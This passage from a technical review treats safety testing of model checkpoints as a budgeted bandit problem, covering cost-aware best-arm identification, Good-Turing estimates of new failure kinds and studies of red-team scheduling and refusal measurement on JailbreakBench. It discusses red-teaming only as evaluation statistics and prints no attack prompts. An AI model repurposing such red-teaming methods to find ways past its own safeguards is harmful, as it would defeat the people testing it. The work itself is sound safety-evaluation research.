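which is always more than 1 + ln(K)/8. For 154 arms the sum gives about 3.8. To extend the proof to yes-or-no results, Goldberger shrinks all the differences until the Kullback-Leibler divergence is nearly proportional to the squared gap, as it is for normal results.

These averages are extreme because each arm is much further behind than the one before it, so a typical set of checkpoints may not cause a loss this large. The theorem doesn't support equal division either. According to Goldberger, other researchers have built an algorithm for three or more normal arms with equal variances that drops inferior arms as it runs and always does at least as well as equal division.

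In *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification*, Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026) give another reason not to overinterpret the negative result. They convert any suitable fixed-confidence algorithm into a fixed-budget one that needs about as many tests, up to logarithmic factors. Their method divides the budget into equal stages and restarts the original algorithm in each, beginning with a very strict limit on errors and then loosening it. It returns the arm chosen in the first stage where the algorithm stops on its own. This is compatible with Goldberger's theorem, which rules out an exact match but not an approximate one.

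The logarithmic factors matter at the developer's budget. For three checkpoints and 10,000 tests, one of the recommended settings gives 11 stages of 909 tests. Distinguishing A from C with 95% confidence takes at least 12,400 tests, so no stage is likely to finish correctly.

### Spending more on the expensive checkpoint

Dividing an index by the price of a test suits a developer who collects failures. Identifying the best checkpoint leads to a different rule. Kanarios, Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Cost Aware Best Arm Identification*, look for the cheapest way to name the best arm with a probability of error of at most δ. For two arms with normally distributed results and a variance of 1, they prove that

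expected cost ≥ 2 × (√c_1 + √c_2)² / gap² × ln(1/δ)

plus terms that grow more slowly than ln(1/δ) as δ shrinks. To reach this bound, the tester should run tests in inverse proportion to the square root of their price.

Suppose a test costs 1 unit of money on one arm and 4 on the other. Under the rule, the cheap arm gets two tests for every one on the expensive arm, so two-thirds of the money goes to the expensive arm. The tester needs an accurate estimate of the difference between the arms, and many tests on one arm can't make up for too few on the other. For the same accuracy, following the rule costs 9 units for every 10 the tester would spend with either equal numbers of tests or equal spending on each arm.

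With three or more arms, no simple formula gives the best division, so it has to be recomputed as results come in. In one example, the arms have average rewards of 1.5, 1 and 0.5 and prices of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Track-and-Stop, which ignores prices, runs 46% of its tests on each of the first two arms, while the price-aware version runs 23% on the first and 72% on the second. A simpler algorithm, Chernoff Overlap, applies the square-root rule and drops arms that are clearly worse. In simulations, including some with yes-or-no results, it performed almost as well as the price-aware version and took a small fraction of the computing time.

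The rule assumes equal variances, which is wrong for checkpoints with different failure rates. The variance of B's results is about three times that of C's. For a given budget, the most accurate estimate of the difference between the two comes from running about 1.2 tests on B for each test on C, even though a test on B costs twice as much.

Kanarios and colleagues let the tester continue until the evidence is strong enough. Li and Cheung (2026), in *Learning with a Budget*, instead fix the budget, which can include several limited resources. Their algorithm divides each resource equally among phases. In each phase, it tests the remaining arms in turn until that phase's share of any resource runs out, then drops the worse half of the arms and carries any unused resources into the next phase.

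For the release decision, three checkpoints require two phases of 5,000 units each. The first phase covers 1,250 tests on each checkpoint. If B is then dropped, the second covers another 2,500 tests each on A and C, bringing their totals to 3,750 each. The developer then picks the wrong checkpoint a roughly estimated 7% of the time, compared with 10% when all three get equal numbers of tests. The error rate falls because units that would have gone to B's tests, which use more units each, go to A and C instead.

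The theoretical guarantee is much looser. Li and Cheung prove that for some problems no algorithm can do much better than theirs, but with three arms the exponents in their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 864. Their simulations with random prices are more informative. With two arms, a test that cost either nothing or one full unit always led to more errors than a test with a fixed price and the same average, and the difference grew as the average price fell. Random prices barely changed the bound on regret, but a wrong choice is a rare event, and it becomes more likely when an unlucky run of high prices uses up the money early.

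### Is any checkpoint safe enough?

A developer may need only a checkpoint whose failure rate is below a release threshold, not the safest one. Li and Cheung (2026) study this problem with fixed confidence in *Closing the Gap on the Sample Complexity of 1-Identification*. The tester must either name one arm that passes a known threshold or conclude that none does.

How much testing this takes depends heavily on the threshold. The table applies the kind of lower bound used earlier to compare A and C, with 95% confidence:

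| Highest acceptable failure rate | Correct answer | Tests needed on average, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | All three qualify | 440 on C |
| 0.3% | Only C qualifies | 11,200 on C |
| 0.1% | None qualifies | 830 on A, 370 on B and 5,500 on C |

At a threshold of 1%, the developer can approve C after a few hundred tests without knowing whether A is safer, whereas comparing A and C directly would take at least 12,400 tests. Approving a checkpoint requires strong evidence about only that checkpoint, but concluding that none qualifies requires evidence against each of them. One could treat the threshold as an extra arm with a known average and look for the best arm, but this would spend tests on unnecessary comparisons.

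The tester does not know which checkpoint will qualify, so some of the budget goes on the search. Under the paper's bounds, the search uses less of the budget when several checkpoints are well below the threshold. If half of 154 checkpoints were, the tester would soon find one by trying a few at random. The upper and lower bounds agree apart from logarithmic factors, which can still be large for a real budget.

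### Counting failures after release

Qin and Russo (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, count both the cost of testing and the losses after release. An experimenter serves a population of n people and may stop the experiment at any time, after which everyone left receives the same arm. The total cost is

cost of each test, added up until the experiment stops + (n − number of tests) × loss per person from the chosen arm

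For the release decision, n would be the number of requests that the developer expects the model to handle, and the loss would be the simple regret of the chosen checkpoint. The price of a test can differ between arms, and the experimenter can also count failures that occur during testing. If almost nothing else counts, the result is Lai and Robbins's coefficient. If every test has the same fixed price and only a wrong final choice matters, the result is the known bound for best-arm identification.

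In all these cases, the lowest possible regret grows like ln n. A good policy stops testing when the chance of a wrong choice is about 1/n. When n is a million requests, that requires about 13.8 units of evidence on the log scale, which takes at least 81,000 tests for A and C alone.

Top-two Thompson sampling is a simple method that is enough for all of these aims. Like ordinary Thompson sampling, it draws a failure rate for each checkpoint and makes the one with the best draw the leader. It then repeats the draws until a different checkpoint comes out best, which becomes the challenger. It tests the leader with a probability that the tester sets, and otherwise tests the challenger. Only this probability depends on the costs. The tests that don't go to the leader should always be divided so that the evidence against each inferior checkpoint grows equally fast.

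Qin and Russo simulated an experiment with six arms and a population of 100 million. Testing the leader less often than ordinary Thompson sampling does made it much shorter and hardly increased total regret. But the theory assumes that the experimenter can choose when to stop and that the final choice matters far more than the cost of testing. A developer whose budget covers only 10,000 tests can't keep testing until it has 13.8 units of evidence.

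Testing may not be worth its cost when a wrong choice does less damage. Suppose the developer is choosing between only A and C, and the released model will handle a million requests. Guessing causes 1,000 unnecessary failures on average. If each failure does as much damage as one test costs, the developer should guess, because running 10,000 tests would cost more than the expected damage. If each failure does as much damage as 100 tests cost, guessing loses the cost of 100,000 tests on average. Running 5,000 tests on each checkpoint reduces the chance of a wrong choice to about 3.4%, and the average total cost, including the tests, to that of about 16,800 tests.

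Harding and Kandasamy (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Costs in Best Arm Identification*, analyse this choice when every test costs the same. For two arms and a fixed penalty for choosing the wrong one, they find that testing is worthwhile only if the gap between the arms exceeds roughly the spread of the results times √c, where c is the cost of a test divided by the penalty. Below that, even a tester who knew the size of the gap, but not which arm was better, should guess. Since the gap is normally unknown, their algorithm drops arms that are clearly worse and limits how often it tests each remaining arm.

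### Finding new kinds of failure

So far we have assumed that every failure is worth the same. Suppose instead that the value of a failure can differ, and that A fails in four ways, each with a probability of 0.001 per test, while B fails in 60 ways, each with a probability of 0.0001. Their total failure rates are still 0.004 and 0.006. We leave C out and keep the original prices.

A developer who spends all 10,000 units on A finds about 40 failures of only four kinds. Spending the same budget on B finds 30 failures of about 24 kinds. The checkpoint with the highest yield is therefore a poor choice for finding new kinds of failure once its few weaknesses are known.

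What matters is the probability that the next test shows a kind of failure that the developer has not seen. This seems impossible to estimate, since it concerns events that have never happened. I. J. Good published a solution in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate is

probability of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of tests

To see why the estimate works, suppose a kind of failure has probability q. The chance that it appears exactly once in n tests is n × q × (1 − q)^(n − 1). Dividing by n gives q × (1 − q)^(n − 1), which is almost q × (1 − q)^n, the chance that it is absent from n tests and appears in the next one. Adding over all kinds gives the estimate, which on average is too high by at most 1/n.

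After 1,000 tests on each checkpoint, A has failed about four times and B about six. On average, 1.5 kinds of failure have appeared exactly once on A and 5.4 on B. The estimated chance of finding a new kind is therefore 0.0015 per test on A and 0.0054 per test on B, which for B is 0.0027 per unit of money. B is now the better choice for finding new kinds of failure, although A still produces more failures for the money.

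Sébastien Bubeck, Damien Ernst and Aurélien Garivier built a policy on this estimate in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (2013). Their problem came from power network security, where engineers try to find as many dangerous situations as possible with a limited number of simulations. The policy, Good-UCB, adds a margin for uncertainty to each source's Good-Turing estimate and samples the source with the highest sum. A developer could divide each source's sum by the price of a test.

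Logarithmic regret is not a useful measure when the aim is to find new kinds of failure, because a checkpoint's value falls as its weaknesses are found. In the ordinary problem, the best checkpoint stays the best, and the loss from each test of another checkpoint stays the same. An informed tester in the example would start with A, switch to B after about 290 tests, and later alternate between them to keep the chance of finding a new kind of failure per unit of money equal on both.

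The total number of kinds is also limited, so a poor policy eventually catches up. With 10,000 units, testing A and B equally often finds about 3.5 fewer kinds than the best division. With 100,000 units the difference is 1.6, and with 200,000 it is less than 0.1. Because even equal division ends with almost no regret, it is more useful to compare how quickly each policy finds a given share of the kinds. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier did this for problems with very many items and proved, under restrictive assumptions, that Good-UCB keeps pace with a tester who knows the probabilities.

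One assumption is that no item can come from two sources, but related checkpoints often fail in the same ways. The estimate still works if the tester counts only the kinds of failure seen exactly once across all tests, and credits each to the checkpoint that produced it. The margin is a bigger problem when failures are rare. It is proportional to √(ln t/n). After 1,000 tests on each checkpoint, that expression is about 0.09, which is 16 times B's estimate. Good-UCB would therefore divide 10,000 units almost equally, as ordinary UCB does.

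The Good-Turing estimate also depends on which failures count as the same kind. If every failure counts as its own kind, the number of kinds seen once equals the number of failures, so the estimate equals the ordinary failure rate. If the categories are very broad, the search seems complete after a few failures, even though serious variants may remain undiscovered.

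## What have experiments with adaptive test budgets found?

No published experiment seems to have divided a test budget among checkpoints of one model. In the closest studies, the model stays fixed and a policy chooses which scenario, prompt or source of prompts to test next. The gains over equal division range from none to a factor of 3.5, depending mostly on how much the arms differ and how often they fail.

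### Finding more failures with 50 tests

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) used 70 airline customer-service scenarios as arms. An agent based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had to book, change or cancel flights for a simulated customer. A trial counted as a failure if the agent's actions and the final state of the system did not match a reference solution, so the failures were mistakes in ordinary work, not responses to an attack. Each scenario also had a preset impact score, from 1 for a simple enquiry to 5 for an irreversible action.

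The researchers collected 824 trials, with 6 to 17 per scenario. They then replayed the stored results 30 times in random order, letting each policy pick the next scenario. The table shows the failures found, weighted by impact. The oracle has an unfair advantage because it has access to every stored result in advance, not just the failure rates.

| Policy | What it uses | 50 tests | 100 tests | 300 tests | 700 tests |
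|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | Nothing | 62 | 124 | 372 | 858 |
| Greedy, by failure rate | Results | 166 | 357 | 708 | 1,056 |
| Greedy, by failure rate × impact | Results and impact | 205 | 382 | 830 | 1,056 |
| Thompson sampling | Results and impact | 205 | 365 | 908 | 1,054 |
| Thompson sampling with scenario features | Results, impact and features | 215 | 375 | 906 | 1,054 |
| Oracle | All stored results | 250 | 470 | 1,006 | 1,057 |

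With 50 tests, Thompson sampling with features reached 86% of the oracle's total, compared with 25% for equal division. Judging by the reported costs, it found about 44 failures and equal division about 22. The failures it found also had a higher average impact, 4.9 compared with 2.9.

Most of the 44 failures probably came from a handful of scenarios. Once a policy finds a scenario that keeps failing, it can repeat that scenario until the stored results run out, and four or five scenarios are enough to fill 50 tests. A developer looking for new kinds of failure would therefore gain less than they might expect from the totals. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more varied ones.

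The policy also spent only 2.8% of its 50 tests on the 24 scenarios that never failed in any stored trial, compared with 34% for equal division. But each of these scenarios had only 6 to 17 stored trials, which is too few to show that it is safe. With 95% confidence, 6 trials without a failure only rule out failure rates above 39%, and 17 only rule out rates above 16%. Checkpoint A would probably have looked just as harmless, since 12 tests on it have a 95% chance of producing no failure.

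None of the policies took cost into account, so the experiment doesn't show how much a price-adjusted index would save. Thompson sampling with features still found five times as much weighted failure per dollar as equal division, partly because its 50 tests happened to be cheaper, costing 6.7 cents in total compared with 9.8 cents. These figures cover only the simulated customer, not the agent. The greedy policy that ignored impact spent more than equal division, so failing scenarios are not always cheap.

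### Prior information or test results?

The table gives a rough estimate of how much adapting to results and using impact scores each contributed. Adapting to results raised the total at 50 tests from 62 to 166, a factor of 2.7. Adding impact scores raised it by another 24%, and adding scenario features to Thompson sampling raised it by 5%. Most of the gain therefore came from adapting to results, although the study did not include a policy that used impact scores while ignoring results.

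The features describe each task before anyone runs it, for example whether it involves a payment. After every test, the policy fits a model that predicts failures from the features, and counts the prediction for each scenario as two extra test results. Two extra results matter only while there are few real ones. In paired comparisons, the features gave a statistically clear benefit at 50 and 100 tests but not at larger budgets. If failures are as rare as on checkpoint A, two extra results would make almost no difference, and the prediction would have to count as hundreds of results to be useful.

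At 300 and 500 tests, the way the policy explored mattered more. Thompson sampling with features found 76 and 46 more weighted failures, respectively, than the greedy policy that used impact. The greedy policy chose a scenario at random 10% of the time, however much it had learned. The theory predicts this weakness, because a policy that explores at a fixed rate cannot be uniformly fast.

Prior information can also come from a trial sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) considers a tester who must choose between Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write test prompts. The paper assumes that Sonnet costs 10 to 100 times as much per prompt. The tester wants to find the single prompt with the highest probability of producing a particular harmful output. After seeing 100 to 1,000 prompts from each model, the tester spends the whole budget, enough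 for 10,000 to 90,000 Haiku prompts, on one model.

Jones and colleagues calculated the probability, p, of the harmful output for each trial prompt from the probabilities that the tested model assigned to its possible next words, then converted p to the score −ln(−ln p). Among the most dangerous prompts, the highest score expected from n prompts grows roughly linearly with ln n, so they fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to the full budget. This method gives the tester a usable number for every prompt, whereas a yes-or-no test of whether a one-in-a-million output appears almost always gives the same result.

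Across 223 settings, the forecast picked the better model 63% of the time. Always choosing the model that was better in more settings would have been right 54% of the time, so the forecast added about 20 correct choices. When the highest probabilities the two models could find differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. The budget did not include the trial prompts, and in some settings Sonnet's trial prompts cost as much as the whole budget. The tester also made only one decision. A policy that kept checking its results could have moved the remaining money after a wrong forecast, but the study did not try one.

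Choosing the next test can also cost money. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies how to order a fixed library of red-team tests, and counts the scheduler's overhead as well as the cost of the tests. In the three-checkpoint example with prices, the index policy found about 33 failures, while running the same number of tests on each checkpoint found 30. Calculating a KL-UCB index costs almost nothing, but if a language model chose each test and added 10% to the test's price, that gain would disappear.

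### Measuring behaviour with fewer tests

Adaptive testing can also make estimates more accurate. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treated each prompt in a benchmark as an arm and ran it repeatedly. The goal was to estimate how many prompts had a success rate above some threshold, for example how many harmful requests the model refused more than 95% of the time.

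For each prompt, let g be the probability, given the results so far, that its success rate is at or below the threshold. The uncertainty about the number of prompts above the threshold is then

variance = sum over all prompts of g × (1 − g)

A prompt contributes most to the variance when g is one half and almost nothing once the answer is clear. The greedy version of the method always runs the prompt whose next result should reduce the variance most. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several tools, it needed 8 runs per question to bring the average error down to half a question, while cycling through the questions needed 14. The greedy version needed about 43% fewer runs on the two agent benchmarks and more than 50% fewer on MT-Bench, which compares two models' answers.

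On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, adaptive testing gave no clear advantage at the 95% threshold. The model refused most requests so consistently that nearly all of them needed the same long check. It takes 59 refusals in a row to establish with 95% confidence that the refusal rate is above 95%, but only 14 for a threshold of 80%. At thresholds of 80% or lower, the greedy method saved 54% to 84% of the runs. To show that every prompt fails less than 0.4% of the time, the rate for checkpoint A, a developer would need 748 safe results in a row on each prompt, so choosing the order cleverly would help little.

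The greedy method also did slightly better than Thompson sampling, whereas random exploration had helped in the airline study. This makes sense because the two studies had different aims. When the reward is a reduction in uncertainty, a greedy policy returns to uncertain prompts even without random exploration.

Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, applied a related idea to models that score other models' responses. A judge may score the same response differently each time, and scores vary much more for some responses than for others. To keep the largest error among the average scores small, their method repeatedly queries the judge about the response with the highest ratio of score variance to queries so far. If the variances are known, each response ends up with a share of the budget proportional to its variance. If they are unknown, the method first divides queries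 equally among the responses to estimate them.

The researchers stored 30 ratings for each of about 1,000 responses, on four qualities and from two judges, and drew from them at random. They say the method roughly halves the number of queries, but their figures show savings that vary more. With 50,000 adaptive queries, the error was lower than with 100,000 equally divided ones in four of the eight combinations of judge and quality, and 6% to 22% higher in the other four. Since the error under equal division fell roughly with the square root of the number of queries, the saving at 50,000 adaptive queries works out at between 30% and 60%. Kher and colleagues report savings of 81% to 88% in a different judging task, using a version of their method for graded scores.

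Saha and colleagues' method depends heavily on its initial period, which they tuned on the same experiments. With 20,164 initial queries it worked well, but with 10,807 its error stopped falling, and after 50,000 queries it was no better than equal division. A likely cause is that their formula sets an upper limit on each variance by multiplying its estimate by a factor. If all the early ratings of a response are identical, the limit is zero and the method never queries that response again.

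Rare failures would make this problem much worse. After 20 tests, checkpoint A has a 92% chance of having produced no failures. If it has produced none, the method would not test it again. KL-UCB avoids the problem because its index stays above zero after any number of safe results. The theorem that supports Saha and colleagues' method requires a much longer initial period. At their settings, it would take about 400,000 queries for 1,000 responses, which is four times their largest budget.

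### When results may not guide the testing

Some statistical guarantees restrict how a tester may react to results. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) predict a lower bound on how many responses to a prompt a model will produce before the first unsafe one, and they aim for a bound that is correct for 90% of new prompts. If a source of failures has a constant rate of 0.004, like checkpoint A, the first failure takes 250 tests on average, and the highest bound that holds with 90% probability is 27.

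Their guarantee requires the limit on the number of responses to be independent of what those responses turn out to be. The tester can therefore use only prior information, in this case predictions from a separately trained model. The method assigns each prompt a cut-off f based on its predicted wait. With probability π, it generates up to f responses, and otherwise it skips the prompt. Each prompt that it does test counts with a weight of 1/π to make up for the ones it skipped, so small values of π make the results noisy. The best plan is to

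minimise the average of 1/π

subject to the sum of π × f staying within the budget

As long as no π reaches 1, the solution makes π proportional to 1/√f. If one prompt's cut-off is four times another's, it has half the chance of being tested and twice the expected number of responses. Kanarios and colleagues derived the same square-root rule for arms with different prices.

The main experiment used 99,442 prompts, a small Llama model and an automatic toxicity classifier. The bounds were correct close to 90% of the time at every budget and varied little between runs. A simpler method that ignored the predictions gave invalid bounds at small budgets. To train the model that made the predictions, however, Davidov and colleagues generated 500 responses for each of about 50,000 prompts. They did not count these some 25 million responses, out of roughly 30 million in the study, against the testing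 budget.

Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, allow more adaptivity. Their method, PROBE, sets an upper bound on the number of steps an agent will need to complete each task as tasks arrive one after another. If a user stops a task early, PROBE decides at random whether to continue it in a sandbox. The probability of continuing can depend on the results of earlier tasks but not on the outcome of the current one. The budget is an average allowance per task, and any unspent part carries over. Burnetas and colleagues' cap on average cost works similarly, but PROBE's limit applies to expected spending. In experiments on software engineering and two other kinds of task, PROBE's bounds were tighter than those of a calibrated baseline, and the share of correct bounds was closer to the target.

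### Would checkpoints show the same gains?

A tester who collects failures can improve on equal spending by at most a factor of the highest yield divided by the average yield. With 50 tests, the oracle in the airline study found four times as much weighted failure as equal division. For the three checkpoints, that factor is only 0.004/0.003, or 40 failures instead of 30.

Prompts can differ much more than this. On JailbreakBench, Kher and colleagues found that the model refused most requests more than 95% of the time, but they calculated a 90% probability that it refused at least one request less than 2% of the time. Checkpoints from one training run are unlikely to differ so sharply on the same prompts.

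Rare failures also slow learning. About 42% of the airline trials failed, and some scenarios failed far more often than others. When one scenario fails 10% of the time and another fails 90% of the time, each test yields about 1.76 units of evidence for telling them apart. A test on C yields 0.0006 units for telling its failure rate from A's. By this measure, 50 tests on such a scenario provide as much evidence as about 140,000 tests on C.

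This changes the budgets at which adaptivity helps most. In the airline study, the advantage of adaptive policies over equal division fell from a factor of 3.5 at 50 tests to 1.2 at 700. The policies quickly found the scenarios that failed often, and later ran out of failures to find. If all 824 trials had been run, every policy would have found the same total. A checkpoint, however, can be tested indefinitely, and its first failure may take hundreds of tests to find. With 1,000 units, even a perfectly informed tester would expect only four failures from the three checkpoints, compared with three under equal spending. The relative advantage of an adaptive policy should therefore grow with the budget until it approaches one third.

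None of these experiments reaches the logarithmic phase. Thompson sampling with features fell short of the airline oracle by 35 weighted failures at 50 tests, 95 at 100, 100 at 300 and 3 at 700. Regret in an ordinary bandit problem can't fall like this, because a policy never gets back what it lost on earlier tests. The other studies measure estimation errors, the accuracy of bounds or a single choice, so the Lai and Robbins formula doesn't apply to them. Observing logarithmic growth with the three checkpoints would require fresh tests and a budget well above 57,500 units, the point where the formula first falls below the worst possible loss. At 20 cents per unit, a run of 57,500 units would cost $11,500.

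The closest experiment to a comparison of checkpoints is a simulation by Kher and colleagues of choosing the better of two systems. Their method picks the prompt that is expected to reduce the combined uncertainty most and runs it on both systems, because if each system got different prompts, part of the difference in scores could come from the prompts. When the budget was only enough to run half the prompts once on each system, the method identified the better system 84% of the time, compared with 73% for cycling through the prompts.

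Both systems always got the same number of tests, so the simulation does not show how to divide a budget between them. It suggests that a developer might gain more by choosing prompts adaptively than by moving tests between checkpoints. But the logarithmic bound assumes that failure rates are fixed, and they would not be if prompts were chosen adaptively. One could restore the assumption by treating each combination of checkpoint and prompt family as a separate arm, but there would then be many more arms to test.
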